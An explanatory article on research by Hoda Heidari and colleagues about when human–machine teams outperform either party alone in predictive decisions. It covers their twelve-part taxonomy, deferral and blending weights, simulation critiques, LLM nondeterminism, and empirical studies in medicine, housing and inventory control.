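# Hoda Heidari on when humans and AI decide better together

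## What is human–machine complementarity, and what could produce it?

Human–machine complementarity occurs when a human and a machine together perform better on a stated measure than either does alone. The machine is usually a machine-learning model, a program fitted to past data so that it can make estimates about new cases, such as whether a borrower will default or whether a defendant will commit another crime if released. Banks, courts and hospitals already use such models alongside human decision-makers, partly in the hope that each will make up for the other's weaknesses. Hoda Heidari, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, has worked with several groups of co-authors on when that hope is reasonable. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, a 2023 paper she wrote with Rastogi, Leqi and one other co-author, sets out twelve differences between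 how people and models make decisions, each of which is a possible reason to combine them.

Beating the better of the two is a harder test than it may sound. Many studies have found that people do better with AI advice than without it. According to *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, that happened mainly because the AI was more accurate than the people to begin with, so they could have improved simply by copying its answer every time. Leaving ethics and law aside, it's then hard to see what the person is for. Rastogi and colleagues therefore require that

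$$F(\pi) > \max\{F(\pi_H), F(\pi_M)\}$$

where $\pi_H$ and $\pi_M$ are the human's and the machine's rules for turning cases into decisions, $\pi$ is the joint rule, and $F$ scores a rule. The score can be any measure of performance, and accuracy is only one option. A newer definition, from a group that includes Heidari, shifts the comparison a little. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, compare the mixed team with teams of humans and teams of AI systems. That can be a tougher standard, since two doctors may also do better than one.

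The taxonomy covers predictive decisions, meaning those that depend only on predicting some outcome. Examples include diagnosing diabetic eye disease and rating a consumer's credit risk. Choosing whether to close a hospital isn't a predictive decision, because even a perfect forecast of the consequences wouldn't settle how much each one matters.

A human and a machine can decide together in two basic ways. Deferral sends each case to one of them, whose answer is final. Blending combines both judgments on the same case. Suppose two patients will stay in a hospital for 10 and 6 days. A doctor predicts 10 and 2, and a model predicts 14 and 6, so each is wrong by 2 days on average. If the hospital defers to the doctor on the first patient and the model on the second, both predictions are exactly right. Averaging the two judgments gives 12 and 4, which is no more accurate than the doctor or the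 model alone.

If the doctor instead predicts 8 and 4 days and the model 12 and 8, each is again wrong by 2 days on average, but deferral doesn't help, because both miss by 2 days on every patient. Averaging their predictions gives 10 and 6, which are both correct. Nobody in a real hospital knows the true answers beforehand, so both methods need some clue about who tends to err where. Rastogi and colleagues describe both with a weight, the share from 0 to 1 that each judgment has in the joint decision. Deferral uses only 0 and 1, while blending uses the values in between.

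### Where the taxonomy came from

All four authors were at Carnegie Mellon when they wrote the paper. Charvi Rastogi was a doctoral student in machine learning, and Kenneth Holstein, of the university's Human-Computer Interaction Institute, was one of Rastogi's two advisers. Liu Leqi finished a doctorate in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon in 2023 and is now an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin. Heidari holds a post in ethics and computational technologies. According to West Virginia University's profile page, *Hoda Heidari*, her current research concerns the risks and benefits of general-purpose AI.

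The work began as a more theoretical project. In an April 2022 preprint, *A Unifying Framework for Combining Complementary Strengths of Humans and ML*, Rastogi, Leqi and two colleagues tried to fit the existing mathematical proposals into one framework, because those proposals rested on different and often unstated assumptions. They considered only one-off predictive decisions in which an independent third party merges two judgments of comparable credibility, and they acknowledged that this left out many practical situations.

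Two shorter versions followed in 2022. Rastogi's *A Taxonomy Characterizing Human and ML Predictive Decision-making*, written for a workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, reduced the abstract to the taxonomy and one lesson, that the way to combine two judgments should depend on why they differ. *A Unifying Framework for Combining Complementary Strengths of Humans and ML*, a poster by Leqi, Rastogi and colleagues for the EAAMO conference, listed eleven differences. The full paper came out in November 2023 at HCOMP, a conference on human computation and crowdsourcing. It added a twelfth difference, the actions open to each party, and had the taxonomy in its title.

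Studies of human–machine decisions had produced mixed results, and Rastogi and colleagues argue that many of these studies gave no reason to expect complementarity. Some hired untrained crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, to solve problems that require expertise. The papers cited for this criticism include an earlier one by Rastogi. Other experimenters removed whatever information only the human would have had. Some studies in real settings such as hospitals did find that the team outperformed both the human and the machine alone, but they often didn't explain why.

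This argument seems right. A crowdworker who reads the same few facts about a defendant that the model receives lacks a judge's training and view of the courtroom, so the crowdworker's failure to improve on the model is little evidence of how judges would do. But the same argument can explain away almost any disappointing result after the fact. It is convincing only if researchers name the expected source of complementarity before they run the study, as the authors ask them to do. Holstein had a related worry from fieldwork. In Northwestern University's *Empowering Human Knowledge for More Effective AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023), he described finding "again and again" complexities that academic research on the subject doesn't typically discuss.

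### Differences in the task and the input

Rastogi and colleagues compiled the list from existing reviews in psychology, machine learning, management and human-computer interaction, without running a new experiment. One was a 2017 review by Lake and colleagues of human abilities that had not yet been automated. The entries therefore reflect what that literature held at the time, and the machines it covered were mostly models trained for a single task.

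The paper describes the human and the machine in the same computational terms so that they can be compared. A decision-maker receives a case $X$, perceives it as $s(X)$, takes an action $a$ from a set $A$, and observes an outcome $O(X,a)$. It chooses actions with a policy, a rule that maps cases to actions. It uses a search procedure OPT to pick that policy from a set $\Pi$ of candidates, drawing on past experience $D$ and looking for a high score on an evaluation function $F$. Any of these ingredients can differ between the human (H) and the machine (M), and eight of the twelve differences amount to an inequality such as $F_H \neq F_M$.

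Humans and models can have different objectives. Most models only minimise expected error, while people usually want several things at once. A banker deciding on a loan considers the risk of default, but may also care about keeping the client and about how the bank likes to lend. When objectives differ, whether the joint decision counts as better can depend on the objective used to judge it. In the authors' framework, the joint decision has its own objective $F$, which someone has to choose and which may match neither party's.

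Even when a human and a machine have the same aim, they may track different outcomes ($O_H \neq O_M$), which the authors call a misaligned construct of interest. Many things people care about, such as a teacher's effectiveness, can't be measured directly, so developers train the model on a proxy available in the data. In the standard example, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined a tool that hospitals used to judge which patients needed care. It predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for need, which contributed to worse decisions for Black patients than for white ones. Health professionals don't equate need with cost, so in principle they could catch the error.

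On the input side, the human and the machine may have different information about the case ($X_H \neq X_M$). A doctor sees how a patient looks and moves, and a judge learns something about a defendant by talking to them. Such information is hard to turn into data, and a machine can't use what nobody has recorded. But part of the gap came from information recorded in forms that machines couldn't easily use, and that part is shrinking. *ComplLLM* (2026), for example, trains language models to find and explain signals in free text that decision-makers have left unused.

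Humans and machines also differ in their past experience ($D_H \neq D_M$). Leqi and colleagues' poster describes human experience as "wide and short" and machine data as "narrow and long". A person brings a lifetime of experience in many domains to each decision, but learns mostly from their own cases and those of a few colleagues. A model may train on the decisions of a vast number of people, but with the same few facts about each case. The description of machine data suits a credit-scoring model, but it fits a large language model poorly because the text used to train it is both wide and long. This matters because the field has moved towards language models. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) cites the growing interest in using them for predictions as a key motivation.

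### Differences in processing

The largest claims in the taxonomy concern how people think and how machines compute. People's models of the world differ from those of machines ($\Pi_H \neq \Pi_M$) and contain beliefs about causes, including an intuitive physics and an intuitive psychology that start to form in early childhood. These beliefs let a person learn from one or two examples. Rastogi and colleagues contrast this with machine-learning models, which use mathematically convenient families of functions, need large samples, and tend to fail when new cases differ from the training data.

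The part about large samples is now somewhat dated. Users can often get better answers from a language model by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, with no further training. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), researchers asked the language model GPT-5 to write test cases for software requirements, and its success rate rose to close to 96% when the prompt included a few examples. But GPT-5 had already trained on an enormous amount of text, so it still needed large amounts of data at an earlier stage. Learning from a few examples also doesn't settle whether a language model represents causes in anything like the way people do, so that half of the contrast may still hold.

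Humans and machines also perceive the same input differently ($s_H \neq s_M$). People are worse than machines at registering small differences between numbers. Both have biases, some useful and some harmful, and opposite biases may offset each other. People also tend to see causes where a statistical model picks up correlations, a tendency the authors rightly treat as both helpful and harmful. A doctor who understands why a symptom occurs can cope with a patient unlike any in the data. But people also infer causes from a few coincidences, and in those cases a model with a large dataset will often be more reliable.

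Humans and machines also differ in how they choose among models of the world to settle on a rule ($OPT_H \neq OPT_M$). Training a neural network takes a lot of computation because it involves a long series of small numerical adjustments, each meant to reduce the error. People use quick heuristics, such as stopping at the first option that seems good enough. These simple rules may have an advantage when the task is very uncertain.

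### Differences in output

A human and a machine may have different actions available ($A_H \neq A_M$). Tutoring software can give a pupil a well-timed hint, while the teacher can also comfort the pupil or go back over last year's material. In screening child-maltreatment reports, a model may only be able to recommend whether to investigate, while the human screener can call to find out more.

This was a fair description of deployed models in 2023, but it is less accurate now that language models work as agents, which carry out a series of steps and use other software. Gonzalez and colleagues describe AI that starts alerts, coordinates the flow of information in a team and asks people clarifying questions. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tests a language model placed between a conventional ordering algorithm and the human who makes the final decision, and compares this with giving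 the human the algorithm's advice directly. The limits on a machine's actions increasingly depend on what an organisation permits rather than on what the software can do. Organisations can change those permissions quickly, so a division of labour based on them may not last.

The difference between human and machine explanations has changed even more. Rastogi and colleagues write that people can give explanations that make sense to others, though these may not match how they reached their decisions. With a machine-learning model, by contrast, one could trace every step of the computation, but the result meant little to a layperson. Language models now produce explanations in fluent prose. Gonzalez and colleagues accordingly list structured rationales among AI's strengths, but they warn that the internal workings remain opaque and that explanations produced after the fact can mislead. Language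 models can thus give understandable explanations, as people can, but with the same risk that the explanations are inaccurate. One can still trace a language model's arithmetic in principle, but with billions of parameters the trace explains very little to anyone.

Neither people nor models communicate uncertainty well. People find it hard to put a number on their confidence, tend to give a flat yes or no, and differ in what they mean by "fairly sure". Researchers have methods for separating a model's uncertainty due to missing knowledge, which more data could reduce, from uncertainty due to randomness in the world. The resulting numbers aren't always well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance may not happen 70% of the time. Language models haven't removed the problem, and Gonzalez and colleagues note that they can present false or outdated information with confidence.

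The entry on consistency needs the most revision. Rastogi and colleagues call a decision-maker consistent if the same input always produces the same output. People aren't consistent in this sense. Studies in medicine, clinical psychology and finance have found the same person judging the same case differently on different occasions, and the time of day or the weather may be enough to change the answer. Rastogi and colleagues wrote that standard machine-learning algorithms don't have this flaw. In a footnote, they set aside randomised models, reasoning that these can be converted into deterministic ones. In the preprint, they had suggested doing this by fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random draws.

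That isn't enough for language models. They normally pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, points out that answers can vary even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely word. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), researchers repeated identical prompts at that setting. One small model, gpt-4o-mini, gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs, and another, llama3.1-8b, in about 9%. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer.

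The main cause is batching, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. A server processes requests from many users together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they go, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. In a model that reasons at length, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a tiny rounding difference early on can lead to a different line of reasoning and affect accuracy. Other users' traffic is irrelevant to the case at hand, much as the weather is to a case before a judge.

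It is less clear how much these differences in wording matter for decisions, since two differently worded answers may recommend the same thing. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, GPT-5's overall success rate barely changed across three runs of the same task. For 10 of the 43 requirements, though, the number of valid test cases changed from run to run, and that kind of variation matters to a patient or a defendant, who cares about a single case. Engineers can remove the effect of batch size on a model's answers, as LMSYS did by using calculations that don't depend on it, but nobody can do the same for a judge's tiredness. Gonzalez and colleagues still credited AI with "unfaltering consistency" in 2026, which is true of a system engineered to be consistent but too generous to a language model as companies ordinarily serve it.

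The remaining difference is time. Models still make more decisions in less time than people do, and people have little time to spare.

### From a difference to a gain

None of the twelve guarantees complementarity. A person whose judgments match the model's except for random noise differs from the model but adds nothing. Slowness may be a reason to give people fewer cases, but it doesn't make anyone's judgment more accurate. Different information looks more promising, since each party may know something the other doesn't, but it helps only if the information bears on the outcome and the method of combination can use it.

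Humans and AI can make different mistakes and still gain little from being combined. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared committees of three human raters with an AI model on questions about AI safety. The committees were right 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%. Each was right on many of the questions the other got wrong, and a perfect method of choosing between them would have failed only where both were wrong. But when the researchers used the answers they had collected to route each question to the committee or the AI, they gained little overall accuracy over the better of the two alone.

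The pattern varied by subject. On deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' goals, the humans got relatively many questions right that the AI got wrong. On bias and fairness, the AI more often had the right answer when the humans didn't. The researchers caution that these differences describe their own set of questions and don't isolate what caused either party to do well, so they may not justify a general rule for which subjects to assign to humans and which to AI.

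## When does the authors' model favour sharing a case over handing it to one party?

To find out which differences call for blending and which for deferral, Rastogi and colleagues turned the idea of weights into a small mathematical model. For case $i$, the joint decision is

$$\pi(X_i) = w_H^{(i)}\,\pi_H(X_i) + w_M^{(i)}\,\pi_M(X_i), \qquad w_H^{(i)} + w_M^{(i)} = 1,$$

where both weights lie between 0 and 1. The joint decision therefore always falls somewhere between the human's judgment and the machine's. The best weights are the ones that give the highest score on $F$, the chosen measure of performance, and there is complementarity only if that score beats the better party's.

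Some existing deferral methods are special cases of this model. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train the machine together with the rule that assigns cases, so that its training can focus on cases that carry a high penalty if passed to a human. Raghu and colleagues (2019) train the machine first and then work out the assignment. In the 2022 preprint's version of both methods, $F$ includes a penalty each time the human decides, so a human who is slightly more accurate than the machine may still not get the case.

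### Measuring who contributes

The paper has two measures of how the parties divide the work over $n$ cases. Across-instance complementarity is the variance of the weights, meaning how much they change from case to case:

$$c_{across} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w_H^{(i)} - m\right)^2,$$

where $m$ is the human's mean weight. Within-instance complementarity is high when the two parties have similar weights on each case:

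$$c_{within} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w_H^{(i)} - w_M^{(i)}\right)^2.$$

Rastogi and colleagues illustrate the measures with three ways of weighting four cases.

| Human's weight on the four cases | Across-instance | Within-instance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0 | 0.84 |

In the top row the machine decides everything. In the middle row each party decides two cases, which is deferral, and in the bottom row they blend every case in the same proportions. (A preprint of the paper has 0.84 for both measures in the bottom row. That must be a misprint, since constant weights have no variance, and the published version has 0.)

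The two measures are less independent than they look. Because the weights sum to 1, each case adds $4w_H(1-w_H)$ to the within-instance total, and averaging over the cases gives

$$c_{within} = 4\left[m(1-m) - c_{across}\right].$$

If you know the human's mean weight, you can calculate within-instance complementarity from across-instance complementarity, $c_{across}$, and vice versa. When the human and the machine have equal weight on average, within-instance complementarity is $1 - 4c_{across}$, so one falls as the other rises.

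Despite their names, neither measure shows whether the team performs better. In the first hospital example, deferring to the doctor on one patient and the model on the other predicted both stays correctly, at 10 and 6 days. Swapping the assignments would give 14 and 2 days, which is worse than either party alone, but across-instance complementarity is 0.25 in both cases. To account for this, the 2022 preprint multiplied both measures by the gain in performance when comparing policies. The published paper omits that step, so its measures describe how the parties divide the work, and the gain has to be checked separately.

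### The simulations

Rastogi and colleagues then ran simulations in which both the "human" and the "machine" were linear models, which multiply each feature by a coefficient and add the results. Every case had ten independent features, and the true outcome was their sum plus random noise with a variance of 1. Each party learned its model from 8,000 training cases, and the researchers used 2,000 separate test cases to compute the best weights. No people took part, so the results show the consequences of particular differences, not how people behave.

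One simulation varied the number of features, $z$, that both parties saw, and split the rest evenly between them. As $z$ rose from 0 to 8, across-instance complementarity rose from about 0.17 to 0.19 and within-instance complementarity fell from about 0.32 to 0.23. The joint decision always had a lower mean squared error than either party alone, but the advantage shrank as the overlap grew. On these results, more shared information favours deferral. Two sentences in the paper's text reverse this, recommending deferral when few features overlap and describing the gains as shrinking when overlap decreases. They look like slips, since they contradict the plotted results and their caption.

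Another simulation gave the human nine features and the machine only the tenth. The researchers varied how useful the tenth feature was by replacing it with zero in some share of cases. Across-instance complementarity barely changed, which they attributed to the human always having most of the information. As the machine's feature became more useful, within-instance complementarity rose linearly and the joint error fell.

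In the remaining simulation, the human and the machine had different objectives. The machine minimised its average squared error. The human followed cumulative prospect theory, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people treat risk, in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. To turn this into a training objective, the researchers used a method from Leqi, Prasad and Ravikumar's *On Human-Aligned Risk Minimization* (2019) that weights each error by its rank. *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Loss Minimization* (2023) explains that this gives extreme losses more importance. At one setting in the paper, the largest and smallest errors count 2.6 times as much as they do for the machine, while a middling error counts 0.2 times as much.

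The joint decision's objective was a mixture of the human's and the machine's, and it did better on that objective than either of them. When the human and the machine had the same objective, across-instance and within-instance complementarity were both around zero. When their objectives differed, across-instance complementarity was fairly high and within-instance complementarity was low, so the model favoured handing a case to one party over sharing it. Rastogi and colleagues call this somewhat unintuitive, because most decisions came from one party even though the objective was mixed.

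### Weights set with hindsight

The paper doesn't specify what information was used to choose the weights, but it appears to have included the true outcomes. Suppose the truth is 10, the human predicts 8 and the machine predicts 13. A human weight of 0.6 gives the right answer, $0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times 13 = 10$. If the human had predicted 11 instead, both predictions would be too high, and the best choice would be to give the human all the weight, for an error of 1. With hindsight, then, blending helps only when the truth lies between the two predictions, and otherwise the closer party should decide alone.

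Weights chosen in hindsight reproduce the plotted values of both measures in the overlap simulation, which is good evidence that the researchers used them. They also lead to joint errors that no real team could match. With eight shared features, each party alone has a mean squared error of about 2. Someone who saw all ten features and used them perfectly would still have an error of 1, because the noise is unpredictable. Hindsight weights bring the calculated error down to about 0.8.

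At the lowest setting in the simulation with the one-feature machine, the machine has no information and always predicts zero. Weights chosen in hindsight would still average 27% for the machine, and would reduce the mean squared error from 2 for the human alone to about 1.2. The error falls only because mixing in zero pulls the human's prediction back whenever it turns out to have overshot.

So the joint results are an upper limit on what a weighted average of the two predictions could achieve. Rastogi and colleagues make a similar point. They call the joint decision-maker a theoretical ideal, warn that real accuracy may be lower because of "inefficiencies of real-world decision-making by a human", and suggest estimating the possible benefit before paying to build a joint system. I think the caveat should go further, because even a perfectly efficient human couldn't choose weights using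 outcomes that haven't happened yet.

### Why overlap seemed to favour deferral

The paper doesn't derive the overlap result, but a short calculation explains it. Say each party has $k$ private features, so that $k = (10-z)/2$. The human's error comes from the machine's $k$ private features plus the noise, and the machine's error comes from the human's $k$ private features plus the same noise. Each error has a variance of $k+1$, and the noise is the only part they share. The error correlation, which is how far the two tend to err in the same direction on the same cases, is therefore

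$$\rho = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

For normally distributed errors like these, the chance that one party is too high while the other is too low is

$$P(\text{truth lies between}) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

The chance is about 45% with no shared features ($k = 5$) and 33% with eight ($k = 1$). When the parties share more features, they miss in the same direction more often, so the hindsight procedure blends fewer cases and gives more of them to whichever party was closer.

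The error correlation comes entirely from the noise, which nobody could know when making the decision. If someone chose the weights knowing all ten features but not the noise, the predictable part of the outcome would lie between the two judgments in exactly half the cases. This would be true however many features the parties shared, as long as each had at least one of its own, so the trend towards deferral would disappear.

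The result would reverse if the person choosing the weights saw only the two predictions. Suppose the parties share no features, and the human's five add up to 3 while the machine's five add up to 2. The best estimate is 5, because each party sees a separate part of the total. A weighted average can't go above 3, so the best option is to defer to the human. Deferring to one party is best whenever the two predictions have the same sign, which is half the time. With eight shared features, the predictions mostly repeat the same information, and the best estimate is usually close to their midpoint. Blending is then the better choice in about 85% of cases.

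This simulation supports the modest lesson that overlap leaves less to gain from working together, but I don't think it supports a practical rule of deferring when information overlaps. Simply averaging the two predictions, with no hindsight, reduces the mean squared error from 6 to 3.5 when the parties share no features, but only from 2 to 1.5 when they share eight. The example with the sum of 5 also shows a limit of the model, because when two parties hold separate pieces of evidence, the right answer may lie outside the range of their judgments. Rastogi and colleagues invite extensions to cases that a weighted average can't capture, and one of their own simulations is such a case.

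### Do different objectives favour deferral?

Error correlation also explains the result for different objectives, but this explanation doesn't support the paper's interpretation. In that simulation, both parties see all ten features, and the data are so regular that moving away from the true coefficients increases errors of every rank in the same proportion. Giving extreme errors more weight therefore doesn't change which linear model is best. With unlimited training data, the machine and a human who overweights small probabilities would learn the same model.

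With 8,000 training cases, the two parties' models differ slightly by chance. Their predictions typically differ by a few hundredths at most, while the noise in the outcome has a standard deviation of 1. Both parties therefore almost always err in the same direction, their errors have a correlation close to 1, and the truth almost never lies between their predictions. Hindsight weights assign nearly every case to one party or the other, depending on whether the noise pushed the outcome up or down. No real system for assigning cases could predict that direction, and choosing the better party each time would gain very little.

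The near-zero scores when the objectives are the same also need careful interpretation, because if two predictions are identical, every choice of weights gives the same decision. By the identity above, both measures can be zero only if one party has all the weight on every case. Splitting the weight equally would have produced a within-instance score of 1 without changing any decision.

Different objectives may still matter in practice, as they could for the banker who also wants to keep a client. But in this simulation, the parties' different objectives didn't lead to meaningfully different decisions, so a bank can't use the results to decide whether to blend or defer.

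### Weights without hindsight

The 2022 preprint has a better way to choose weights. There Rastogi and colleagues let them depend on a case's features and on its expected outcome, but not on how the case actually turned out. Let $\mu$ be the expected outcome, $h$ the human's average judgment of the case, $q$ the machine's prediction including any bias from its training labels, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the human's judgment when they see the same case repeatedly. The best human weight is

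$$w_H = \frac{(h-q)(\mu-q)}{(h-q)^2+\sigma^2},$$

cut off at 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range.

Suppose a patient's true risk is 0.8. A doctor estimates 0.8 on average, and a model always estimates 0.6. If the doctor is perfectly consistent, the formula gives the doctor a weight of 1. If the doctor's estimates have a variance of 0.04, the weight drops to 0.5. Averaging the two estimates then halves the expected squared error around the true risk, from 0.04 for either alone to 0.02. Although the model is always wrong about this patient, averaging reduces the error from the doctor's random variation by more than it adds in bias.

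Human inconsistency is a reason to share a case, and it doesn't depend on knowing the outcome. In a small example in the preprint, the human saw both features but was inconsistent, and the machine saw only one. The best weights were partly shared, whereas a consistent human would have decided every case alone. Within-instance complementarity was 0.075 and across-instance complementarity was 0.16. In a companion example, where each party saw a different feature and both were consistent, the figures were 0.048 and 0.18.

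Using the formula requires knowing the expected outcome for each case, and anyone who knew that could use it as the prediction. A real team would have to estimate from past decisions how the human and the machine tend to err. It would need enough of those decisions to tell a consistent difference between their errors from chance, and that difference would have to persist after the human began working with the machine.

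## Do real human–AI teams outperform their better member?

On average, human–AI teams have done worse than their better member. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better party (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 below) and 0.64 standard deviations above people working alone. So AI usually helped people, but giving the whole task to the better party would typically have produced better results.

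The type of task mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, human–AI teams did 0.27 standard deviations worse than their better member alone. When people created something, such as text or an image, the teams did 0.19 better. However, only 34 of the 370 effects came from creation tasks, and that gain could be due to chance. The taxonomy is about decisions, so the loss is the relevant result here.

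The result also depended on whether the human or the AI was better alone. When the human was better, teams outperformed the human by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. On bird photos, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

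That may be true, but part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. The AI added 9 points to people's accuracy on birds and 14 points on hotel reviews, but on the reviews the team had to beat an AI that was 18 points ahead of the people. The pooled results look similar. Teams improved more over people working alone when the AI was the better party (0.74) than when it wasn't (0.46).

In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, and their average gain was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87. The meta-analysis therefore provides almost no evidence about deferral, which is half of what Rastogi and colleagues wanted to understand.

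The meta-analysis also found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis, offers a possible reason. Most of the studies gave participants little opportunity to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. Explanations were associated with gains in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out, and with losses in studies that didn't. Because this compares different studies, something other than feedback may explain the difference.

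### Testing two sources of complementarity

In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments directly relevant to the taxonomy. One tested the effect of information that only the human has. The other tested the effect of different abilities to process the same information, which covers several of the taxonomy's entries.

In the information experiment, participants estimated the prices of 15 houses, saw a model's estimate of each, and then adjusted it. The model's estimates were based on the street, the city, the floor area and the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. One group of 53 people saw only these facts, and a second group of 48 also saw a photo of each house.

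In the ability experiment, 144 people sorted 15 distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as dogs and aeroplanes, again answering before and after seeing the AI's answer. Seventy-six people worked with an ordinary image model. The other 68 worked with a "complementary" model, whose training also used people's answers to improve its accuracy on pictures that people found hard. Both models got 4 of the 15 pictures wrong.

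| Average error | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, no photo | $251,282 | $163,080 | $160,095 |
| House prices, photo for the human | $200,510 | $163,080 | $148,009 |
| Pictures, ordinary model | 30.0% | 26.7% | 24.7% |
| Pictures, complementary model | 29.5% | 26.7% | 14.6% |

The team's error was 9% below the model's with the photo but only 2% below without it, and that 2% difference could be chance. Both picture teams beat their AI, but the complementary model helped far more, even though it was no more accurate on these pictures than the ordinary model.

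These results also show how far real people fall short of the hindsight ceiling. If someone had picked the closer of the two estimates for every house, the average error with photos would have been about $101,000. The teams closed about a quarter of the gap between the model's error and that figure. With the complementary picture model, they closed about half the gap.

The house experiment can't show how much of the gain came from people and the model having different information. The photo told people something the model didn't know, but it also made them much better at valuing houses, and a more accurate partner might have helped anyway. The picture experiment avoids this problem because both models were equally accurate on the 15 pictures used, but Hemmer and colleagues chose those pictures to make them so. On the full test set, the complementary model was wrong 34% of the time and the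 ordinary one 27%. Someone buying the complementary model would therefore get a less accurate AI, and the experiment doesn't show whether the team would still be better on unselected pictures.

### Ordering stock with a language model

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* found complementarity with a language model. In a classroom experiment, 69 people played a game in which they ordered stock of a single product over many periods, without knowing future demand or exactly when deliveries would arrive. Each person played three games based on real data, with a different arrangement in each.

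The researchers converted profits to a normalised score. People advised only by a conventional ordering algorithm scored 0.466 on average, and those advised by a language model that had seen the algorithm's recommendation scored 0.534. The language model and the algorithm scored 0.482 without a person. Measured against the better baseline in each game, the human–AI team gained 10.2%. The "human alone" baseline already included the algorithm's advice, so the result is about adding a language model for people who already use software.

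In a third arrangement, the language model placed the orders and people could give it general guidance every four periods. That scored 0.464, no better than leaving the people out.

People seem to have helped in the same way as the language model, but on different occasions. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as stock in transit. The language model sometimes missed this, and people then ordered more than it recommended. When the product was a blazer, they also adjusted for the seasons. A team can therefore gain without a clear division between human and machine strengths, as long as each catches some of the other's mistakes.

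The average score could have risen even if no individual did better than both their own baseline and the AI, because weak players could have copied the language model while strong players ignored it. Nobody played the same game under two arrangements, so the researchers compared the distributions of scores and estimated that at least 60%, 30% and 36% of people in the three games did better than both. These figures are probably too high, because with about 23 people in each group, two samples from the same population could easily differ by 16 percentage points on this measure. The 60% is well above what chance would produce, but the other two are less convincing, and the average individual gain was clearly positive only in the game with the 60% figure.

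### When doctors and AI disagree

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) examines seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In three of the studies, the final decisions were more accurate than both the doctors' initial diagnoses and the AI's answers. The doctors alone were more accurate than the AI in those three studies, and the AI was more accurate in the other four, which matches the pattern in the meta-analysis.

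Their main theorem assumes that the final decision never departs from an answer on which the doctor and the AI agree. In that case, the team beats the AI only if doctors are right more than half the time when they overrule it, and beats the doctors only if the AI is right more than half the time when they switch to its answer. In all seven studies, the AI was right more than half the time when doctors switched to its answer. But in the four studies without complementarity, doctors were not right more than half the time when they overruled the AI. In the study on knee scans, for example, radiologists overruled the AI 440 times and were right 202 times.

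Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but in their own counts the doctors lost much more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. Across those four studies, doctors kept their original answer in 74% of disagreements and were right in only 43% of those cases. When they switched to the AI's answer, they were right 80% of the time. All four studies used simulated AI, though, and doctors may respond differently to a system they know from daily work.

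Pooling answers by a fixed method avoids this reluctance, because nobody has to be persuaded. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than either kind alone, because the two made systematically different errors. This is good evidence that people and AI can complement each other in diagnosis, but it doesn't show that one doctor consulting one AI would outperform both.

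### What can a team guarantee in advance?

The simulations by Rastogi and colleagues set the weights on the human and the AI in hindsight. A real team needs a rule it can use before anyone knows the outcome. One natural rule is to follow whoever is more confident, which might seem safe if both are well calibrated.

A team that follows its more confident member can do worse than either member alone, even when both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a doctor and a model judge the same 35 patients. On 27 patients, both are 90% sure and right. On 3, the doctor is 90% sure but wrong, while the model is 60% sure and right. On another 3, their roles are reversed. On the last 2, both are 60% sure and wrong. Each is perfectly calibrated and right on 30 patients, but following the more confident one gives the right answer on only 27.

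Peng, Garg and Kleinberg's "no free lunch" theorem (2025) shows that this problem is general. It covers any fixed rule that turns the probabilities given by two or more calibrated parties into a yes-or-no decision. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, in some situations it does worse than the least accurate one. This rules out a guarantee for every situation, but a rule can still succeed in a particular hospital. To know that it will, the hospital needs to know something about how the two parties' errors are related. Campagner and colleagues therefore overstate the theorem when they describe it as showing that complementarity is generally impossible if the rule considers only overall accuracy.

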